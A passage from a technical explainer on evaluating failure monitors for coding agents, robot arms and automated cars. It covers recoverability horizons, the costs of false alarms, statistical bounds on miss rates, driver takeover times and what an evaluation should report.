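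The gain of 5.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6, and the gain of 3.2 points has an interval of 1.2 to 5.2. The researchers calculated both by resampling the 500 runs 10,000 times as if the runs were independent. But the runs cover only 100 issues, and runs on the same issue tend to end the same way. If the effects of restarting had a correlation of 0.4 within an issue, both intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide. The larger gain would still be clearly positive, but the interval for the smaller one would reach zero. Resampling whole issues would give the correct width. The advantage over cold restarts was statistically significant for this agent but not for either of the other two on its own.

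Srinivasan and colleagues got a less favourable result for cold restarts when the new attempt could use only the tokens left from a fixed allowance. Letting the run continue solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 settings they tried. They didn't test restarts that keep the earlier edits, and RestartSmart gives each new attempt a full allowance, so the two studies are compatible.

### When a miss can injure

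In a car, a missed failure can injure or kill someone. A false alarm is usually less harmful because it only causes needless braking, though that can lead to a rear-end collision. This difference is a reason to set the alarm threshold lower than for a coding agent, but the low base rate of failures is a reason to set it higher.

*EvoEye*'s results at the intersection show how strongly the choice between two thresholds depends on how common collisions are. The looser threshold detected 34 more collisions than the stricter one and raised false alarms in 22 more safe drives. It is therefore better if a missed collision is more than about two-thirds as bad as a false alarm, which it obviously is. But three-quarters of the test drives ended in a collision. If only one drive in 1,000 did, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the looser threshold would add about 1,900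 false alarms for each additional collision it detected.

The choice of threshold then depends on how bad a missed collision is compared with a needless stop. If a missed collision is as bad as 10,000 needless stops, the looser threshold is better, even though it causes 1,900 needless stops for each collision detected, but if it is only as bad as 1,000, the stricter threshold is better. The figures of 10,000 and 1,000 are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that the car avoids every collision its monitor detects.

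## RESCUE: whether an alarm comes in time to help

The comparison of thresholds for a car assumed that the car avoids every collision its monitor detects. But a correct alarm can still come too late, or the response to it can fail. *RESCUE*, an October 2026 study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tests this for simulated robot arms. The researchers return the robot to saved moments of an attempt, try a response from each one and count how often the robot then completes the task.

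### One alarm, two responses

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary car in its lane, and its monitor raises an alarm 1.5 seconds before the collision. The alarm falls within *EvoEye*'s three-second warning window, so it counts as correct. The car is 45 metres from the obstacle. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, gives formulas for the acceleration that each manoeuvre requires. In this case they reduce to:

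braking: speed² / (2 × distance) = 30² / (2 × 45) = 10 m/s²

steering: 2 × sideways distance / time² = 2 × 2 / 1.5² = 1.8 m/s²

The sideways distance is 2 metres because both cars are assumed to be 2 metres wide. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the alarm comes too late for braking, which had to begin 1.9 seconds before the collision. But there is still time to steer into the next lane if it is free.

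The review calls the time left for each manoeuvre "time to brake" or "time to steer", and the longest of these times "time to react". No fixed number of seconds can replace them, because at half the speed the same car could start braking as late as 0.9 seconds before the collision.

An emergency system can also intervene too early. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, calculate when the system should take over from a driver who can no longer avoid the collision comfortably. The driver may find an earlier intervention a nuisance.

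A robot arm that has gripped a bowl badly has a similar deadline, but no simple formula gives it. *RESCUE* measures it by experiment.

### Running an attempt again from saved moments

The method has five steps:

1. Let the robot attempt a task and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. Each saved state is a checkpoint.
2. Restore a checkpoint and let the robot continue from there several times, with small random changes to its movements so that the runs differ.
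3. Restore the same checkpoint and do the same with an intervention.
4. Estimate the chance of success for each option.
5. Find the last checkpoint at which the better option reaches a required chance of success. This is the recoverability horizon.

The main results use a required chance of 50%, and repeat analyses use 30% and 70%. Each run gets only the time left in the original attempt, which has a limit of 220 steps.

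The researchers ran each option four times per checkpoint, and 16 times where the result was close to the required chance of success. When k of n runs succeed, they estimate the chance of success as the lower quartile of a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution, which is below the raw success rate unless that rate is very low. Meeting the 50% criterion therefore takes at least ten successes in 16 runs. Using the lower quartile makes it less likely that a few lucky runs will make a hopeless state look recoverable.

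The intervention is a fixed sequence of movements lasting 20 or 30 steps. The arm freezes, in some cases lowers and opens its gripper, then retracts, and the policy resumes control. The researchers tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. They recorded 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed, and ran 128,340 continuations, called branches, from 10,083 checkpoints.

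### How many failures were still avoidable

The main tests use 481 variants of the LIBERO-Plus tasks for each policy. The table counts the failures with at least one checkpoint that meets the 50% criterion.

| Policy | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the scripted intervention | Median horizon, continuing | Median horizon, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 | step 44 | step 64 |
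| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 | step 90 | step 70 |

With OpenVLA-OFT, 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable checkpoint under either option. The researchers tested every saved checkpoint, so the robot was probably unlikely to succeed from the start in those runs. As with the coding agents' hard issues, a monitor can predict such failures, but its alarm can't help prevent them.

The intervention can also be worse than continuing. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, continuing could recover 50 of 51 failures, but the intervention could recover only 43. With more noise, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures and the intervention 41.

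The horizon often comes before anything visibly goes wrong. In attempts where OpenVLA-OFT ran without intervention and the robot dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so an evaluator who treats the drop as the failure would accept some alarms that come too late. For the monitor in *SAFE* (2025), human annotators instead marked the moment when they thought they should take over, which is closer to a horizon but relies on their judgement.

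For every monitor tested, the alarm came after the horizon for continuing in more than half of the failures that had both. The steps-since-progress monitor counts how long the gripper has stayed within about a centimetre. With OpenVLA-OFT, its alarms in failed attempts came at step 133 on average, long after the median horizon.

The researchers caution that a late alarm isn't necessarily evidence that the monitor is badly timed, because the horizon often comes early. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm raised at a random moment would come after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures. The timing of a monitor modelled on SAFE was within the range expected from random alarms.

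To check their estimates, the researchers took 20 OpenVLA-OFT failures and ran both options 32 times at each of the 560 checkpoints, for 35,840 runs in all. The verdict changed at nine checkpoints for continuing and six for the intervention, but no failure changed between recoverable and unrecoverable. The horizon moved in three failures for continuing and one for the intervention. Three may be a large share, because if the 20 failures resemble the full set, only about four of them would have a horizon for continuing.

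The check also showed that recoverability doesn't always fall steadily with time. In 8 of the 20 failures, the intervention's probability of success fell and then rose again by more than chance would explain. An alarm before the horizon can therefore still come when the intervention is unlikely to work.

### What it costs to act on an alarm

Even if a response can work, acting on every alarm may cost more than it saves. The researchers calculated this for the simplest response, stopping the attempt and starting again. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt takes time worth 0.1 resets. If p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures caught, the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is worthwhile is

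p / (1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm)

With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts fail, and an alarm based on steps since progress catches 87.9% of those failures. Stopping a failing attempt at step 133 instead of 220 saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot must be reset and try again. The alarm therefore saves more than it wastes only if the false-alarm rate is below 1.0%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

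In 1,000 attempts, about 121 correct alarms would save 11 resets, and 63 false alarms would add 78. The net increase of 67 resets, divided by the roughly 800 attempts that still succeed, matches the published figure of 0.0835 extra resets per completed task. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would cause a net increase in resets if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

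These figures depend on how heavily a reset is weighted relative to a successful attempt. The researchers varied the weight of a typical successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor produced a net loss at every value. By the same formula, it would break even at about 1.3 resets, so a reset would have to count for less than about four-fifths as much as a successful attempt for the monitor to help. That might be realistic if the arm only has to return to its starting position, but not if a person has to rearrange the objects.

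All 262 failures were timeouts, so catching one early saves only time. If an alarm prevented a broken plate or a collision, it would be worth far more than 87 steps, and the break-even false-alarm rate would be higher.

### High scores and higher costs

The researchers compared the monitors on five detection and timing criteria. Three are versions of AUC-ROC, and one is the share of alarms that come before the horizon. The fifth, from *VLA-FAIL* (2026), combines accuracy and alarm time, as time-weighted accuracy does. A monitor passes a criterion if its entire 95% confidence interval is better than a reference value. It passes on cost if the interval shows that acting on its alarms has a lower cost than never intervening.

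| Monitor | Detection and timing criteria passed | Cost criterion passed | Estimated excess cost in the main tests, in resets per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | 13 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0.084 with OpenVLA-OFT |
| Action jerk (abrupt changes in commands) | 13 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0.056 with OpenVLA-OFT, 0.070 with π0.5 |
| SAFE-style, two versions | 30 of 30 | 0 of 6 | 0.499 with OpenVLA-OFT (one version) |
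| Sampling disagreement | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0.024 with π0.5 |

The SAFE-style monitor passed every detection and timing criterion but had the highest cost, because it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts. Failing the cost criterion doesn't prove that a monitor does harm, since the interval may include zero. The evaluation sets overlap, so the totals of 61 of 75 and 0 of 15 aren't independent.

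Some of the gap comes from inflated detection scores. Every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so the number of checkpoints alone predicted failure with an AUC-ROC of 1.000. When the researchers used only the early part of each attempt, the AUC-ROC of steps since progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Choosing thresholds to minimise resets per completed task didn't help much. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test attempts. Monitoring was more useful when failures were common. In the tests with a weakened robot, the SAFE-style monitor reduced resets per completed task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043, in an evaluation where 34% of attempts failed.

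### Changing the response

When the same alarms triggered the scripted intervention instead of a reset, the excess cost was 3 to 13 times smaller, but no monitor clearly helped in the main tests. The scripted intervention is crude, and other simulation studies with better responses to alarms report gains. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a robot arm retraces its recent movements after an alarm, which reduced failures by 19% to 48% on a set of long tasks.

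In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the policy rewrite the rest of its planned movements when the camera images differ from a prediction. Success in undisturbed attempts rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. They also compared several ways of rewriting from the same saved state. The best one rescued 16.9% of deliberately disturbed attempts and harmed 2.8%.

For software agents, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off as

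change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × h

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and h is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening helps only if p is greater than h / (r + h).

The monitor had an AUC-ROC of 0.94, but acting on its alarms cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering test from 64% to 38.5% at best. For another agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and h about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. That agent failed in 89% of attempts, above that rate, and intervening helped slightly.

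A monitor can instead learn to predict whether a response will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored software agents to earlier states on ALFWorld and compared continuing, quitting and handing over to an expert. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. No threshold on the failure score could separate these two groups well. Training the same kind of model to predict the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, reduced the average loss relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

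### Measuring the horizon on real machines

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that restoring arbitrary states is possible only in simulation. A real robot can't put a spilled liquid back in the cup, and nobody can replay a real traffic situation exactly.

For simple, repeatable tasks, researchers can get close. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) used a robot that carries objects on a tray at high speed. They repeated each failed movement, pressing the emergency stop at different times to narrow down the last moment at which stopping kept the object on the tray. An alarm after that moment counts as a false positive, even though the object does fall. The researchers call the process labour-intensive. Their search also assumes that stopping always works before a certain moment and never works after it. That is plausible for an object sliding off a tray, but the *RESCUE*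 results show that it doesn't hold for every intervention.

Without a horizon, a developer can still use ordinary records of attempts to calculate the break-even false-alarm rate for resets. For other responses, Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating r and h with a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without intervention. On a real robot, the developer would have to let some of those tasks fail, which rules out the pilot for collisions.

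### Detection scores as a first filter

Detection scores are still useful for deciding which monitors to test further. An evaluator can calculate them from recorded attempts, and they stay valid when an engineer changes the response to an alarm. Evaluators can also use them to rule out some bad monitors that a cost comparison can miss. *RESCUE* includes an inverted version of steps since progress, which gives its highest failure scores when the robot is moving well. This monitor failed all five detection and timing criteria in all four evaluation sets, yet it had a lower cost than random alarms at the same rate in all four.

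A clock that stops every attempt still running at a fixed step passed 14 of the 20 detection and timing criteria, so a useful filter has to correct for attempt length. When the break-even false-alarm rate is about 1%, recall at that rate is more relevant than AUC-ROC.

But the filter shouldn't be too strict. If a monitor raises an alarm only when a response can help, every hopeless attempt counts as a miss. With OpenVLA-OFT and the scripted intervention, a perfect monitor of this kind would raise an alarm in only 33 of the 66 failures, a recall of 50%.

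## What a safety claim needs beyond a good score

A claim that a monitor makes a car safer is a prediction about roads and drivers that weren't in the test. *RESCUE* measured whether acting on an alarm helps, which is one part of such a claim. The claim also depends on how many separate failures the test contained, how common failures are in use, how much time an alarm leaves for a response, and how many false alarms the driver has to tolerate.

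### How many failures a test needs

A monitor with a perfect record may still miss many failures in use. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For EvoEye's 25 detected highway collisions, the bound is 11.3%. A monitor that misses one collision in nine would still catch all 25 in about one test out of 20. For larger tests the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 failures without a miss (299, to be exact). Each miss raises the number:

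| Upper bound on the miss rate | Failures needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply when the evaluator fixes the size of the test in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding failures until the bound looks good will be overconfident.

Testing a monitor takes longer when the car fails less often. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) notes that Comma AI, a maker of driver-assistance software, claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018. A disengagement is when control passes from the automation back to the human driver. At that rate, collecting 299 failures would take about 300 hours of driving, while a car that fails once every 100 hours would need about 30,000 hours.

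### Failures that are not independent

The formula counts independent failures, and most test data contain far fewer of these than the totals suggest. Neighbouring frames are the clearest case. EvoEye's highway test has 1,242 positive frames, but they come from 25 collisions with about 50 frames each. If k frames come from each collision and their results have a correlation of ρ, n frames provide about as much evidence as

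n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,242 frames are worth about 31.

Repeated laps cause the same problem on a larger scale. A car that leaves the road at a sharp bend on one lap will probably leave it there on the next, and a monitor that recognises the bend will catch both failures. ThirdEye had a recall of 100% on the benchmark of faulty driving networks, where about 230 failures came from 20 drives. The upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.3% if all 230 failures were independent, but 13.9% if the failures within each drive had a single cause.

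With injected faults, the researcher also chooses what goes wrong. The lunar-lander tests used nine kinds of fault. A hundred runs with a stuck engine control show how well a monitor handles that fault from different starting positions, but they provide almost no evidence about a kind that wasn't tested. Average recall over the nine kinds doesn't estimate recall in use either, because real faults don't occur equally often.

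### Seven seconds ahead on real roads

Car makers seldom publish recordings of their cars' failures. For the dissertation *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* at the Technical University of Munich, Kuhn (2022) had access to six months of BMW test drives near Munich, in all kinds of weather and with a human safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn treats every disengagement as a failure, whether the driver took over or the car's own safety checks returned control to the driver.

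The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each one and added 2,549 ten-second clips chosen at random from undisturbed driving. Together the clips last 14 hours and 10 minutes. The journal paper on the same project, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), describes its data as "14 hours of autonomous driving". If that dataset was built the same way, about seven of those hours come from the ten seconds before a disengagement.

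The monitor in the dissertation averages the failure probabilities from three neural networks, then averages the result over the last three seconds. One network uses the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn, another uses camera images, and the third uses the car's planned paths. The monitor's AUC-ROC was 0.956, compared with 0.915 for the images alone and 0.852 for the car's motion alone.

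The journal paper, which uses only the camera and the car's motion, reports over 85% accuracy seven seconds in advance at a false-positive rate of 20%. "Accuracy" here probably means recall, since the dissertation describes its own 86% figure both as accuracy and as the share of failures predicted. With the planned paths added, the false-positive rate fell below 15%. The headline of TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, leaves out the false alarms. The seven-second figure follows from the test's design, because the clips are ten seconds long and each network needs three seconds of data.

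In continuous driving, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 20% would give false alarms for about 12 minutes of every hour. If each alarm lasted ten seconds, the driver would get 72 an hour. The next table applies the base-rate formula to the journal paper's two figures, counting the last seven seconds before each disengagement as positive.

| How often the car fails | Share of alarm time that precedes a failure | False-alarm time per failure |
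|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of both kinds of clip | 81% | – |
| Six times an hour | 4.8% | 2 minutes |
| Once an hour | 0.8% | 12 minutes |
| Once in 100 hours | 0.008% | 20 hours |

If a car fails once an hour, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.17% for half of the alarm time to be justified.

The table's figures depend on the false-positive rate staying at 20% in ordinary traffic, but it would probably vary a lot with the situation. In Kuhn's data, cars drove more slowly before a disengagement than in undisturbed driving. The network that uses only the car's motion seems to have learned this difference, because the normal clips it classified correctly were on average almost twice as fast as those it misclassified. Left turns also caused errors. Drivers might therefore hear alarms constantly in slow city traffic but rarely on a clear motorway. A stricter test would compare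 disengagements with undisturbed drives through the same junctions at similar speeds.

Disengagements are also an imperfect label because, as Kuhn acknowledges, not all of them would have led to a crash. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, drivers described taking over because they were uncomfortable or didn't trust the car with an upcoming manoeuvre. One pressed the accelerator during a left turn across oncoming traffic without waiting to see whether the car would speed up enough. A monitor trained on such events partly learns to predict when people become nervous. That may be useful, but a recall of 86% for disengagements doesn't measure recall for accidents.

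The number of failures is one of the study's strengths. Kuhn tested the motion network on 255 clips that end in a disengagement and 255 that don't. With 255 independent failures, a recall of 86% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Cutting the clips into thousands of overlapping three-second samples doesn't narrow that margin, because neighbouring samples share 29 of their 30 readings. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because the 255 normal clips last less than 43 minutes in total. A monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of four an hour.

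### Time to take back control

Seven seconds is much longer than *EvoEye*'s three-second window, which is based on research into seat belts and driving simulators. An automatic brake or a belt tensioner can act within three seconds, but a driver looking at a phone may not.

Researchers measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. In road data from four manufacturers, the averages were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but many of those drivers were probably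 test drivers already watching the road.

A monitor has to warn early enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who were reading when the takeover request came took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses and are often modeled with a lognormal distribution. If these drivers' times followed one, only about a quarter of them would have reacted within three seconds, and one in 20 would have needed more than 7.8 seconds.

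After the driver's first input, the car still needs time to brake. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 metres per second, full braking had to begin 1.9 seconds before the collision, so an average driver would need the alarm at least 4.6 seconds ahead and the slow reader at least 9.7 seconds. An alarm at the very start of EvoEye's window would leave the average driver 0.3 seconds for braking. These figures roughly agree with two earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues. One judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered ten seconds adequate.

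Subtracting an average takeover time from the warning time can still mislead, because people respond faster when they have less time. In another review cited in the meta-analysis, drivers given three seconds' warning took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those given seven took 3.04 seconds. But Liang and colleagues report in their takeover review that short warnings also lead to overreactions and poorer control.

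Beyond a certain point, warning drivers earlier no longer makes the takeover safer, and they may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. An evaluator could set the reaction period the same way and report separate results for a driver who is watching the road and one who is reading, because a monitor might pass for the first and fail for the second with the same alarms.

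### A false-positive limit for each reaction

When the car itself responds, the acceptable false-positive rate depends on how it responds. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) uses this relationship to set limits for a system that predicts where pedestrians will walk.

The Bosch researchers recorded 74 hours of city driving in southern Germany, during which pedestrians crossed in front of the car 2,238 times. For each crossing, they calculated the smallest time gap, meaning how long the car would have taken to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. The median was 2.84 seconds, and about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than 2.1 seconds. From this they defined a comfort zone, the stretch of road that the car will cover in the next three seconds. The monitor's score is the predicted probability that a pedestrian will be inside the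 zone a given number of seconds from now.

| Prediction made for | False-positive rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 second ahead | 2.5% |
| 2 seconds ahead | 5% |
| 3 seconds ahead | 10% |
| 4 seconds ahead | 15% |

If a pedestrian will be in the car's path in one second, the car has to brake hard, which is dangerous if the prediction is wrong. With four seconds left, it only needs to slow gently and can correct a mistake. The researchers report recall at each of these four rates.

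The reasoning supports stricter limits for stronger reactions, but the researchers chose the four values by judgement and didn't derive them from a tolerable number of needless stops. The rates apply only when the car is less than five seconds from the pedestrian, so the number of false reactions depends on how often that happens. Suppose a car spends five minutes of every hour that close to pedestrians who will stay out of its way. At a 2.5% rate, it would wrongly predict an imminent conflict for 7.5 seconds an hour. If each error lasted half a second and triggered the brakes, the passengers would feel 15 needless hard stops an hour. At 15%, the car would slow down gently without cause for 45 seconds an hour, which the passengers might hardly notice.

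An evaluator can also start from the number of false reactions that passengers would accept. If the limit is one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours, the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most one of 1.2 million three-second windows, a false-positive rate of about 0.00008%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. A manufacturer with a test fleet can collect that much driving data, but none of the driving benchmarks described so far contains nearly as much.

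### What drivers do with false alarms

If a person has to respond, the monitor's recall is only an upper limit on the share of failures it can help with. The useful share is

recall × share of correct alarms that the driver acts on

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold can raise its measured recall and make the car less safe, because drivers who hear many false alarms may ignore correct ones. Suppose a monitor catches 86% of failures, but its drivers act on only one correct alarm in four. It can then help with at most 22% of failures. A stricter monitor that catches 60% could help with 54% if its drivers act on nine correct alarms in ten. These response rates are invented for illustration.

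Recordings can't provide the missing response rate. The BMW monitor was trained and tested on past drives, so no driver ever heard its alarms. Takeover experiments don't provide it either. Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers that a request or a critical event made necessary. They found that people took over faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This is to be expected when alarms are real and drivers are practising, but it doesn't show how drivers respond after 50 false alarms in a row.

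To measure how false alarms affect drivers' responses, an evaluator would have to let drivers use the system at the false-alarm rate expected on the road, for long enough to form habits, and include a few simulated emergencies. Comparing groups with different false-alarm rates would show how quickly responses decline as false alarms increase. Without such a trial, a developer can claim that the monitor detects failures early, but not that drivers will respond in time.

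### What the standards leave to the developer

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both apply to this kind of claim. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a perception system can't recognise a pedestrian in glare. Broken hardware falls under ISO 26262. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 prescribes a recall or a false-positive rate for a runtime monitor, so the developer has to set the targets and justify them.

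A universal rate would make little sense, because the tolerable number of false alarms depends so much on the response. Without one, though, a buyer can't infer from conformity with either standard how often the monitor is wrong. The buyer has to look at the developer's targets and the test conditions under which the monitor met them. Cheng and colleagues note that developers often define those conditions only implicitly, through the data they happened to collect. Unless someone has written down where and when the car is supposed to drive, nobody can check whether the test had a realistic base rate.

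### What to report

A reader can check a monitor's score, and recalculate it for other conditions, if the evaluation states:

- what counted as a failure, how many there were, and how many separate drives, places or kinds of fault they came from
- the warning window and reaction period in seconds, and how the count treats early and repeated alarms
- how the evaluator chose the threshold, and on which data
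- the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at that threshold, with the unit (frame, window or drive)
- the hours of safe driving in the test, and the number of separate false alarms in them
- the failure rate in the test and the rate expected in use
- the lead time for every failure, with the missed ones included
- the scores of a monitor that always raises an alarm and of a simple rule, such as elapsed time or current speed
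- what the car or driver does after an alarm, and how often that worked when someone tried it

A few sentences can cover most of this, as in this invented example: "With a threshold fixed on earlier drives, the monitor warned of 280 out of 300 disengagements, each from a different drive, at least five seconds ahead. In 900 hours of other driving, it raised 45 separate false alarms." The miss rate is 6.7%, with an upper bound just under 10%, and a false alarm occurs once every 20 hours. An operator whose cars fail once in 100 hours can work out that a failure will follow about one alarm in six.
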